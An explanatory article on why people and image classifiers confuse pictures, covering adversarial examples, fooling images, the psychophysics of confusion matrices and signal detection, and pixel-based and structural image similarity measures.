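# Images that people confuse: real resemblance or failures of vision models

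## What it means to confuse two images

To confuse two images is to give them the same name although they show different things, or to give one of them the other's name. People do this, and so do image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures with words such as "cat" or "bagel". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their labels from large collections of photographs. They match people on many standard tests but still make errors that no person would make. For example, a change too small for anyone to notice can turn the label "panda" into the name of another animal. Some human errors look somewhat like the networks' errors. Vision scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether the two have a common cause, and the answer affects how well a network can serve as a model of human sight.

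Three examples show different kinds of confusion. A chihuahua's face and a blueberry muffin both have small dark spots on a tan background, and at a glance people can take one for the other. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes photographs of cats that were deliberately altered so that networks labelled them dogs. People who saw the altered photographs for about a fifteenth of a second also chose "dog" more often. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) includes a round golden blob that depicts nothing in particular. AlexNet, an influential network, labels it "bagel", with "pretzel" as the second-ranked label.

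The chihuahua and the muffin are a human-confusable pair, meaning two images of different things that people often mistake for each other. The term also covers an original image and an altered version of it, if people classify the two differently. The blob is a fooling image, a pattern that looks meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as an object. The altered cat is an adversarial example, roughly an input built to make a classifier err, although the exact definition is disputed.

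### How a classifier arrives at a label, and how an attacker changes it

To a classifier a photograph is a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network passes them through a series of layers, and each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers that come out of a late layer are the image's embedding, the network's internal description of it. A final step turns the embedding into one score for each available label. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of this research, has 1,000 labels. The scores zᵢ become probabilities through the softmax formula:

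pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A network that gives an image scores of 5, 3 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "muffin" converts them to probabilities of about 88%, 12% and under 1%. The probabilities must add up to one, and the list usually has no entry for "none of these", so even a meaningless blob gets a label. A high probability means only that one score is well above the others. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered photographs until they became coloured noise, choosing each change so that the network's label stayed the same. The probability of the original label remained close to 1 throughout.

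Changing a label takes a perturbation, an addition to the image's pixel values, and the usual way to find one borrows the machinery of training. In training, a program computes how a tiny change in each weight would alter the network's error, and shifts the weights accordingly. These rates of change make up the gradient. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Elsayed and colleagues repeated this step:

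x ← clip(x − α · sign(∇J(x)))

Here J is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the attacker wants, so lowering J raises that probability. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel value should move, and α is the size of the step, two units on a scale from 0 to 255. The clip operation keeps each value within a fixed limit ε of the original. This limit, called the perturbation budget, was 32 for the cats and dogs.

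Small changes to an image can be enough to change a classifier's answer because their effects add up across many input values. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) works through the simplest case, a classifier that computes one weighted sum w·x and answers according to its sign. If every input value shifts by ε in whichever direction moves the sum toward the opposite sign, the sum moves by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 150,528 inputs and weights averaging 0.01 in size, a shift of 1/255 per value (one step of colour, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1) moves the sum by almost 6, although each change is invisible on its own. The same argument applies within each piece of a neural network built from the common "ReLU" function, because each piece behaves like a single weighted sum.

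Researchers state the budget in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and a typical limit is 8/255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures the total change. Neither is a good guide to how different two pictures look. On a 224-by-224 photograph, moving every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12, and so does turning a seven-by-seven-pixel black square white. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, each with an L2 change of 19. One has a pineapple in place of the bird, and the other has random noise through which the bird is still visible.

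An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any incorrect label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen beforehand. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, changed a standard network's label for a photograph of bananas to "baseball", "power drill" and "African crocodile" in turn, altering each pixel value by at most 1%. The network had been trained on ordinary images without defences. Adversarially trained networks, also called robust networks, are trained to keep the same label under worst-case small perturbations. They resist attacks better but can still be fooled. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong robust networks that correctly label 71% to 80% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and 42% to 62% under attack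 with a budget of 4/255.

All this requires access to the network's gradient. An attacker without it can compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so any experiment that shows people adversarial examples made for networks is a test of transfer. Elsayed and colleagues computed their perturbations on ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. Two networks outside the ten gave the wrong label in 57% to 89% of cases. When the researchers turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them, at most 1.5% of the labels changed. Transfer is not guaranteed, however. Borji's noise-like images kept their label on a second network about 97% of the time for handwritten digits, 36% for small photographs and 10% for ImageNet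 photographs.

### Three readings of a confusion

Two images can get the same name because of shared features, an exploited flaw or changed content. With shared features, something visible in both pictures supports the label, as the dark spots do for the muffin and the chihuahua. With an exploited flaw, the image has little in common with the class it is assigned to, and the error comes from a weakness in the observer or the model. The bananas labelled as a crocodile seem to be an example. With changed content, the alteration has turned the picture into a picture of something else, so whoever reports the new thing is correct.

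Even small perturbations can change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and their networks still classified it as a 3. They also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could alter its label. When they redrew digits by hand within that limit, the network's labels matched those of human labellers only 12% of the time, because the digits had changed while the network's labels stayed the same, as guaranteed.

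Photographs provide weaker evidence in the same direction. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that human accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, levels off near 90%, because some attacks produce images that no longer fit their original labels, though its human evaluation was small. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports showing a lecture audience two photographs altered within the usual limit of 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the attacked network had. Two pictures shown to one audience are little evidence of how common this is, but they do show that an attack counted as successful need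 not be a failure of the network. Whether an attack changes what people see probably depends on which network the attacker uses. In a simplified mathematical model, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) derives that perturbations made using standard networks leave the human label unchanged, while those made using robust networks tend to change it.

The three readings lead to different expectations on four tests.

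| Test | Shared features | Exploited flaw | Changed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score from a system that had no part in making the images | The two confused images score as alike | The image scores no closer to the wrong class than chance would give | The altered image scores closer to the new class |
| Longer viewing | The right name may come, but the likeness stays visible | The error tends to disappear | The new name stays |
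| Closely competing labels | The confused label still wins | Choices fall towards chance | The new label still wins |
| Other people and other networks | They make the same confusion | They do not, unless they have the same flaw | People agree on the new name |

All of these tests are imperfect. Similarity scores have errors too, and there is a theoretical reason to expect them. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always placed images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. A similarity score is therefore fallible evidence, and it is most useful when it comes from a system unrelated to the one under attack.

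Giving viewers more time is a good way to check whether a perturbation changed what a picture shows. Viewers without a time limit generally gave the original label to the pictures made by Elsayed and colleagues, so the pictures of cats presumably still showed cats. Extra time is much less useful for distinguishing between the other two explanations of why a hurried viewer says "dog". The viewer's fast visual processing may be flawed, or the perturbation may have added faint but real dog-like features, which the rest of the picture outweighs once there is time to look.

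When people choose a label for an image from a list, the alternatives need to fit the image about as well as the network's label does. Otherwise people can pick the network's label on colour alone, as they probably would if they had to call a golden blob a "bagel" or a "pinwheel". *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) tested both kinds of alternatives on ten fooling images. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when all four suited the visible colours and shapes. Guessing would give 25%, so most of the above-chance agreement on these images came from the choice of alternatives.

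Agreement among networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks trained on the same photographs may well share the same flaw. Agreement among people who disagree with a network is stronger evidence. Reznik and colleagues generated images that pairs of robust networks labeled differently, then asked people to choose between the two labels. On images generated with a given network, that network's label matched an individual person's choice about half the time, which is chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. People evidently saw something in the images that the networks' labels did not track. Because the images were generated to make networks disagree, these results don't measure error rates on ordinary photographs.

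An image can also be confused with another for more than one reason. The same perturbation might exploit a flaw in the network and contain a trace of something that people respond to.

### What counts as a mistake

Two of the three readings assume that somebody has made a mistake, and the definition of an adversarial example is contentious on this point. Elsayed and colleagues adopt an earlier definition, under which an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. They stress that this doesn't require the model's answer to differ from a human's. A model asked whether a number is prime, for example, should follow arithmetic even where people in a hurry get it wrong. If a difference from the human answer were required, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible by definition. For a similar reason, they reject the requirement that the change be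 imperceptible, because a change that alters what a person reports has altered what that person perceives.

The argument is sound for primes but harder to apply to pictures. A photograph of a cat records a real cat, but once a computed perturbation is added, the image no longer corresponds to any physical scene. Elsayed and colleagues concede that it is philosophically difficult to name the true class of such an image. They assume that the true class is the label people gave the clean photograph and that small perturbations do not change it. They support this assumption by noting that people with unlimited time still give the original label. The standard is therefore still human judgment, specifically that of people who have had time to look. They add that any attempt to fool unhurried people would need a better source of truth than human labels.

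Other definitions include human judgment. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* uses g(x) for the class a human would give an image x: 1 for a panda, −1 for a wombat, 0 for nonsense. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example to x for a classifier h if the distance between them is at most δ, g puts both in the same class other than 0, and h classifies x correctly but x′ incorrectly. On this definition, Fort's house is not an adversarial example, because people had assigned it to another class, and neither is the "bagel", because it was nonsense to begin with. If h and g are the same person's answers, that person cannot be fooled, which is the consequence that Elsayed and colleagues object to. Letting g be an unhurried viewer and h a hurried one avoids this.

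Tramèr and colleagues describe a broader sense, which covers any input that someone made so that the model's answer would differ from that of an ideal labeller who may also answer "garbage". This sense includes the "bagel", which the narrower one excludes. More recent usage tends to be narrower. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the term for a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one. Zhou and Firestone remarked in 2019 that the definition was not fully settled, and it still isn't.

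Wichmann and Geirhos think that loose use of the term "adversarial example" has done damage by suggesting a deep similarity between networks and people that does not exist. They want to keep adversarial examples separate from visual illusions, from hard images that any observer may get wrong, and from ambiguous images such as the drawing that can be a rabbit or a duck. They are troubled that a tiny change can make a network put nearly any photograph into nearly any class. Their "crocodile conjecture" holds that this is impossible for people. To refute it, someone would have to make viewers call the bananas a crocodile in a forced choice between those two answers, changing each pixel value by at most 1% and allowing at least 100 to 200 milliseconds of viewing. The altered cats and dogs fall far short of this test because the permitted pixel change was over twelve times larger, the viewing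 time was shorter, and the classes were related ones that people already mixed up in about a quarter of the trials.

This is a fair criticism of people who cite the experiment as proof of human adversarial examples, but it is less decisive as a point about definitions. Wichmann and Geirhos's formula applies to one image at a time, so a single picture of a cat could satisfy it if a small change made people take it for a dog. The requirement that such changes work on arbitrary images concerns how vulnerable an observer is in general. A person might be fooled by a few altered images without being as broadly vulnerable as the networks.

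The opposing suggestion is that illusions are the human counterpart of adversarial examples. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) describes an illusion as showing a gap between how something is and how it appears. The visual system relies on assumptions that work well in ordinary scenes, for instance that a surface in shadow is lighter than the light reaching the eye would suggest. An illusion is a picture in which such an assumption leads to an error. Elsayed and colleagues call their images a new class of illusions, shared by brains and computer vision models. Wichmann and Geirhos agree that if people did have adversarial examples, these might well count as illusions. But they deny that illusions are adversarial examples, because each known illusion depends on a very particular arrangement. Illusions also produce a small number of errors that psychologists can describe, whereas attacks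 on networks can produce almost any error the attacker chooses.

That contrast is real, though some of it may reflect how people search. Attackers have the network's gradient and can test millions of candidate images, whereas people found illusions by chance and through patient work by hand. Wichmann and Geirhos grant that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether human adversarial examples exist, but they consider it exceedingly unlikely.

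Illusions also bring back the problem of the true class. In a well-known example, two squares of a chequerboard are the same grey on the page, but the one in a painted shadow looks lighter. A viewer who calls them different is wrong about the ink but right about the board in the picture. The squares still look different after long viewing, even to someone who knows the trick, so an error that survives long viewing does not by itself show that the content of an image has changed.

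## How human confusion is measured

The basic record of confusion is a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each kind of thing people saw and one column for each answer they gave. Suppose that viewers glimpse 100 photographs of chihuahuas and 100 of muffins, must answer "dog" or "muffin" each time, and produce these counts:

| Photograph | Answer "dog" | Answer "muffin" |
|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua | 95 | 5 |
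| Muffin | 20 | 80 |

These imaginary viewers took muffins for dogs 20% of the time and dogs for muffins only 5% of the time. Response bias, a tendency to prefer one answer whatever the picture, is a more likely explanation for this difference than muffins looking four times as much like dogs as dogs look like muffins. Someone who always answers "dog" gets every muffin wrong and every dog right, no matter how alike the pictures look.

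Psychologists learned to separate the two influences largely by flashing letters at people. Some errors are predictable from the letters' shapes. *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?* tested whether added noise can help people identify letters. Its participants confused E with F, and earlier researchers had found similar confusions among D, G, O, Q and U. *Alphabetic Letter Identification* (Mueller and Weidemann, 2012) reviewed more than a century of this work. Researchers had attributed accuracy to some mixture of similarity, bias and perceivability (how easy a letter is to make out), but had rarely if ever estimated all three together.

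### Separating similarity from bias

The usual tool is the biased choice model, which goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and R. Duncan Luce:

P(j | i) = bⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σₖ bₖ sᵢₖ

P(j | i) is the probability that a viewer gives answer j to a picture of i. sᵢⱼ is the similarity between i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model assumes that similarity is the same in both directions and that everything has a similarity of 1 to itself. bⱼ is the viewer's bias towards answer j. The weight of answer j is bⱼ times sᵢⱼ, and P(j | i) is that weight divided by the total weight of all the available answers.

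With two answers the unknowns are easy to find by hand. For a muffin, the odds of "dog" against "muffin" are 0.20/0.80, which the model equates with s × b(dog)/b(muffin). For a chihuahua, the odds of "muffin" against "dog" are 0.05/0.95, or s × b(muffin)/b(dog). Multiplying the two makes the biases cancel:

s = √(0.20 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.95)) ≈ 0.115

Dividing one by the other makes the similarity cancel instead, and leaves a bias of √4.75, or about 2.2 to 1, towards "dog".

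If the dog and muffin photographs are equally similar in both cases, viewers with no bias would mistake about 10% of muffins for dogs and 10% of dogs for muffins, while viewers with a ten-to-one bias towards "dog" would mistake 53% of muffins for dogs and 1% of dogs for muffins. People could therefore mistake half of the muffins for dogs in one study and a tenth in another, even if both studies used the same photographs.

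The calculation also assumes that everyone in the table has the same bias. If half the viewers lean ten to one towards "dog" and the other half ten to one towards "muffin", their pooled results show 27% errors in both directions. The formula then returns no bias and a similarity of 0.375, more than three times the value for any single viewer. It is safer to fit the model to each person first and then average, provided that each person has done enough trials. Rare errors make this difficult because a viewer who never calls a dog a muffin gets a similarity of exactly zero, so researchers commonly add half an error to each count first.

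A table with two possible answers cannot test the model, because the model has two unknowns and can always fit the two free error rates perfectly. Three answers give six free rates for five unknowns, and 26 letters give 650 rates for 350 unknowns, so in these cases the model can fail to fit the data.

Differences in perceivability can appear as bias in the formula. Unbiased viewers might err 5% of the time on pictures they see properly, but fail to see one muffin in three, perhaps because the muffin photographs are dark, and then guess. They would call muffins dogs 20% of the time and dogs muffins 5% of the time, as in the table. The result would look like a preference for "dog", but the cause would be poor lighting. The assumption that similarity is symmetric is also open to doubt. People more readily say that a portrait resembles its sitter than that the sitter resembles the portrait, and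 the model counts any such asymmetry as bias.

With more letters, researchers can compare these explanations. *Revealing the influence of bias in a letter acuity identification task* used a model in which each letter has a noisy template that responds to the image, and the template with the largest response determines the answer. The model fitted people's errors much better when the templates differed in bias than when they differed in sensitivity. It fitted best with substantial biases and small differences in sensitivity. So when letters are hard to read, people's answering habits can explain much of why they report some letters too often and others too rarely.

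### From similarity to distance

Similarity can also be expressed as distance in an imaginary space where things that look alike lie close together. Shepard (1957), in *Stimulus and response generalization*, assumed that the probability of confusing two stimuli decays exponentially with the distance between them:

s = exp(−d)

For the muffins and chihuahuas, the distance d is −ln 0.115, or about 2.2. Shepard treated confusions between responses as a separate process with its own distances. For example, a viewer might see the muffin correctly but press the wrong one of two neighbouring keys.

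The exponential rule later became known as the universal law of generalization. Most of its support came from simple stimuli, but *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports that it also holds for three sets of natural images, based on judgments from 2,406 people in the United States.

The exponential rule has an exception for the pairs that people confuse most. In *On Exemplar-Based Exemplar Representations*, Nosofsky (1988) recalls that his own data on highly confusable stimuli followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, s = exp(−d²), instead. Similarity falls with distance under both curves, but at different rates. If someone retouched the muffins until their distance d from the chihuahuas was halved, unbiased viewers would make about 25% errors under the exponential rule and about 37% under the Gaussian one.

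Shepard replied that Nosofsky had measured failures of discrimination rather than generalization. A person who generalizes can tell two things apart but still judges that they belong to the same class, whereas a failure of discrimination occurs when noise in perception or memory keeps the person from telling them apart. The psychologist Daniel Ennis expressed this distinction mathematically. In his model, each picture produces a slightly different internal impression every time, so it occupies a cloud of points in the space instead of a single one. The similarity of any two points still decays exponentially with distance, but when two clouds overlap heavily, their Gaussian spread masks the exponential curve. Nosofsky found the idea highly promising but noted that nobody had yet tested its quantitative accuracy.

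For look-alike pictures, it matters whether viewers failed to tell two things apart or only accepted a label because of a resemblance, since a confusion matrix records both in the same cell. A viewer who calls a muffin a dog after a brief flash has probably failed to tell them apart. Someone who studies a golden blob with no time limit and agrees to call it a "bagel" can see that it is not a photograph of one.

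### The same errors in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes the two-answer case with clouds in one dimension. Every glimpse gives the viewer some amount of evidence for "dog". The amount varies from glimpse to glimpse along a bell curve, and the curve for chihuahuas lies higher than the curve for muffins. The viewer answers "dog" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p below it, then:

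d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.20) = 1.64 + 0.84 ≈ 2.5

c = −½ [z(0.95) + z(0.20)] ≈ −0.4

The criterion c measures how far the cutoff lies from the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means that these viewers need less evidence to say "dog" than to say "muffin". With the cutoff at the midpoint, they would err about 11% of the time in each direction, close to the 10% from the choice model. The two methods give similar results because, with two answers, the choice model is equivalent to signal detection with a slightly different bell curve, the logistic. The results diverge only when biases are extreme.

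### Conditions that create or hide confusion

Most people with time to look never mistake a muffin for a dog, so experimenters make the task harder, usually by showing the picture for only a fraction of a second. Because a picture leaves a brief trace in the visual system after it disappears, many experiments follow it with a mask, a busy pattern that interrupts further processing. The mask can determine whether an effect appears. For example, readers identify a letter better inside a word than inside an unpronounceable string, and the advantage is large with a patterned mask but small or absent without one.

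Masks also affect the results. Mueller and Weidemann ran two experiments with masks of different shapes and fitted a statistical model that estimated perceivability, bias and similarity together. The mask affected all three, although some aspects of similarity stayed the same across masks. A confusion matrix from a single masked experiment therefore partly reflects the mask, and confusions that persist when the mask changes are better evidence that the pictures look alike.

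Short exposures also increase the effect of bias on viewers' answers. If a shorter flash halved the viewers' sensitivity to about 1.2 and left their criterion at −0.4, they would take 41% of muffins for dogs and 15% of dogs for muffins. The gap between the two error rates would grow from 15 percentage points to 26, even though their bias had not changed. In the letter-acuity study, people's over- and under-use of particular letters shrank as the letters got larger, and a bias of constant size predicted the change. An error that appears only when viewers are hurried may therefore come partly from a bias they already had, which affects their answers more when the evidence is weak.

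The list of permitted answers also affects measured confusion. Suppose that viewers may also say "cookie", with the same bias as "muffin", and that muffins have a similarity of 0.3 to cookies. The choice model then predicts that 65% of answers to muffin photographs will be "muffin", 19% "cookie" and 16% "dog". The share of "dog" falls from 20% to 16% although the photographs are the same. The ratio of "dog" to "muffin" remains one to four, because in this model an extra option reduces the shares of all existing options by the same proportion.

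People identify letters and words better when there are fewer options, but *Modeling the Effects of Choice-Set Size on the Processing of Letters and Words* (2004) shows that models based on Bayes' theorem overestimate how much a shorter list helps readers. This result also conflicts with Luce's choice model. It is therefore risky to use a formula to convert error rates from a two-option task to a ten-option task.

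Wrong answers that are too easy to rule out inflate the score. In the experiment with noisy letters, participants chose among nine letters, so guessing should have been right one time in nine. For most letters, the guessing rate was closer to one in two, because the nine were not equally confusable and participants could rule out many of them from a vague impression. Dujmović and colleagues ran into the same problem with fooling images.

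Asking people to name pictures and asking them to compare the same pictures can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a clear picture of a muffin might give evidence for "dog" that lies, on average, four standard deviations below the cutoff for answering "dog". If a slight alteration raises that evidence by a quarter of a standard deviation, the proportion of "dog" answers rises from about 3 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000, which no experiment of ordinary size could detect. If viewers are instead shown both versions and asked which is more dog-like, signal detection theory predicts that 57% will pick the altered one, and a few hundred trials may be enough to distinguish this from chance. The comparison is much better at detecting a faint influence, but it doesn't show that anyone would ever mistake the muffin for a dog.

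Other methods don't ask people to name what they perceive. In *Perceptual similarity and clustering in braille letter recognition*, fluent blind readers felt two letters and decided whether they were the same or different. Their accuracy and response times for every pair produced a similarity matrix that isn't affected by preferences for particular letter names, although a reader can still lean towards answering "same" or "different". Researchers can also ask people to rate how alike two pictures are, or to pick the odd one out of three, which marks the other two as the most alike.

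Ratings and odd-one-out choices are useful for pairs that nobody would confuse. A confusion matrix for the 1,000 ImageNet labels has 999,000 cells for errors, and nearly all of them would be empty in any practical experiment. But people who have time to rate pictures also use what they know about the things shown. They may rate a chihuahua as more similar to a Great Dane than to a muffin because the Great Dane is also a dog, even though people would mix up only the chihuahua and the muffin at a glance.

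Identification errors can mislead in other ways. Several researchers had taken errors in naming letters and digits as evidence that two items seem less alike when many other items resemble them. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, objected that nobody had directly varied the number of similar items, so other properties of the characters could have caused the errors.

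### What a task can hide

The choice of task matters most when researchers compare people with machines, because a program's answer is available in full but people often perceive more than they can report. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) used sound instead of pictures to show how large the difference between what people perceive and what they report can be. Earlier researchers had stripped synthetic voice commands of the audio features that a speech-recognition program did not need. The program still recognised the commands, but none of the human listeners could write one down, so the researchers concluded that the clips were unintelligible to people.

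Lepori and Firestone made new clips by the same method and set easier tasks, with 100 recruits for each of five experiments. Some listeners heard a clip forwards and backwards and chose which version contained English, a strict control because both versions have the same length, loudness and frequencies. They were right 70.6% of the time. Listeners who labelled single clips as speech or non-speech were right 62.2% of the time. Others heard a familiar phrase without its last word, such as the saying about crying over spilled milk, and picked the missing word from two options with 67.6% accuracy. In the final experiment, listeners chose the answer to a spoken sum and were right 64.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in every case.

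To check whether the answer options helped people hear the message, Lepori and Firestone revealed the two words only after the clip had finished. Accuracy was 69.8% on trials where the listener played the clip just once. With the sums, someone who caught only the word "minus" might pick the smaller number. Listeners still scored 67.8% on the problems where that strategy gives the wrong answer.

The contrast between 0% and 67.6% exaggerates the improvement, since someone who heard nothing would score 0% at transcription but 50% at choosing between two words. If people either know the word or guess, 67.6% correct means they knew it about 35% of the time. The wrong word also came at random from another phrase, so recognising one word was often enough to choose correctly. Even so, people heard about a third of the messages well enough to complete them, so they were hearing much more than noise.

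Listeners were correct 70.6% of the time when comparing two clips and 62.2% when labelling one, but this gap need not reflect any difference in hearing. A listener comparing two clips has two samples of evidence and doesn't need a criterion for which label to give. The labelling results correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.6, from which signal detection theory predicts about 67% correct in the comparison. The original 70.6% is somewhat above that prediction, and a repeat of the experiment gave 63.8%, somewhat below it.

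Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, generalises the point with a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). An English speaker who cannot follow a long sentence with several nested clauses still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to the question of how to compare language models with people fairly.

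Firestone proposes three guidelines for comparing people with image classifiers: put human-like limits on machines, put machine-like limits on people, and fit the task to each. For example, human vision is sharp and colourful only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network may receive a picture equally sharp everywhere. People can also normally give any answer they like, while a network is usually limited to a fixed list of labels. Either difference could lead a person and a network to different answers even if they had similar internal knowledge.

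This reasoning could excuse any failure, since one can always blame the task. Firestone's safeguard is that a fair test must also be able to confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to talk, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar, which made a real difference in competence more plausible.

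The safeguard works less well against overstating the resemblance. Sensitive tasks can pick up very slight effects, and someone who tries enough of them will probably find one on which people and a network agree a little more often than chance. Such agreement shows that people pick up some of the information the network uses, but not how much weight they give it when they recognise things in ordinary life. To judge that, the size of the effect and how hard the wrong answers are to rule out matter more than whether the result beats chance. The principle also applies to machines, since a network's top label is only one measure of what it has extracted from a picture. Lepori and Firestone leave open whether networks need more sensitive tests too.

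### The noise ceiling

A model that predicts human answers cannot be right every time, because people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that disagreement. Suppose 20% of viewers call each muffin photograph a dog, and 5% call each chihuahua photograph a muffin. A model does best by always giving the majority answer, which matches 80% of viewers' answers for the muffins and 95% for the chihuahuas. With equal numbers of both, the ceiling is 87.5%.

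Suppose instead that every viewer calls the same 20 muffins dogs and the same 5 chihuahuas muffins. The confusion matrix is identical, but a model that mislabeled the same 25 photographs would match every viewer on every picture, so the ceiling on agreement is 100%. The errors in this case depend on something in the particular photographs. Researchers who want to know whether people and networks misclassify the same pictures therefore need the answers for each image, from which they can calculate measures such as error consistency.

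Nobody knows the true majority answer for an image, so researchers estimate it from a limited number of participants. They commonly leave out one participant at a time, find the most frequent answer among the others for each image, and count how often the person left out gave that answer. They then average the results over all participants. Reznik and colleagues used this kind of estimate to measure agreement among people on their generated images.

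Leaving one person out makes the estimate of the ceiling slightly too low, because the majority in a small group may differ from the majority of all viewers. If 80% of all viewers would say "muffin" but each image has only four viewers, the majority of the other three agrees with the fourth 74% of the time. Keeping the person in the group makes the estimate too high, because everyone helps to predict their own answer. Some researchers report both figures as the lower and upper limits of the ceiling.

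For ratings and percentages, researchers estimate reliability by splitting the participants at random into two halves, averaging each half's responses to every image, and correlating the two sets of averages. The correlation between halves, r, underestimates the reliability of the full group, which is 2r / (1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the full group is 0.75. Even a model that predicted the true average for every image would then correlate with the measured averages at only √0.75, or about 0.87. A model that scored 0.80 would therefore be much closer to the best possible score than it seems.

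## How similarity between images is computed

A distance like the one in the choice model is estimated from people's errors, so it exists only for pictures that people have already been asked to identify. A similarity measure is calculated from the images themselves, and researchers can apply it to any pair. No viewer takes part in the calculation, but most measures now in use rely on neural networks, stored human judgments, or both. They are therefore less objective than they may seem, which limits what researchers can conclude from them about a confusion.

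### Pixel distance

The simplest measure subtracts one image from the other, value by value. For two images x and y, the Lp distance is:

‖x − y‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 2 gives the L2 norm, and letting p grow without limit gives the L-infinity norm. Researchers also use an "L0 norm", which counts the pixels that differ. All three compare images pixel by pixel and ignore how the values are arranged. If a chequerboard with squares one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, so all three distances are as large as they can be, yet the picture looks the same. Blurring, by contrast, changes an image's appearance a lot but leaves it only a small L2 distance from the original.

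Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small Lp distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. To show that it isn't necessary, they used small photographs of a dog and a horse that other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. The altered photographs still look much like the originals, but each differs from its original in at least 3,010 of 3,072 colour values and by an L2 distance of at least 15.8. A network labelled the altered dog photograph a cat and the altered horse photograph a truck.

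Researchers ran three online studies with 399 participants to show that a small distance between two images isn't sufficient for them to look similar to people. Each participant saw 25 images and picked one of ten labels for each. Some saw originals, some saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network, and some saw images about as close to the originals but meant to mislead people too. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

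| Limit on the change | Images | Originals | Meant to fool a network | Meant to fool people as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: about 4–5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | Small photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 | Small photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The low scores in the last column probably have different causes. A member of the team edited the digits by hand, and people who misread them rated their confidence at 4.2 out of 5 on average. Those digits had presumably become other digits, like the redrawn ones in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues. For the photographs, confidence fell to about 3, so many viewers may have been unable to make out what was there. The L-infinity limit was also about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues say that published attacks may still be invisible, but that the distance limit alone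 does not guarantee it.

### Structural similarity

The structural similarity index (SSIM), introduced in 2004, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For a window x in one image and the matching window y in the other:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when a window is almost black or almost uniform. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

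Suppose an image window has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Making every pixel lighter by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.89. The L2 distance is about the same in both cases, but the noise lowers SSIM more because it disturbs the pattern.

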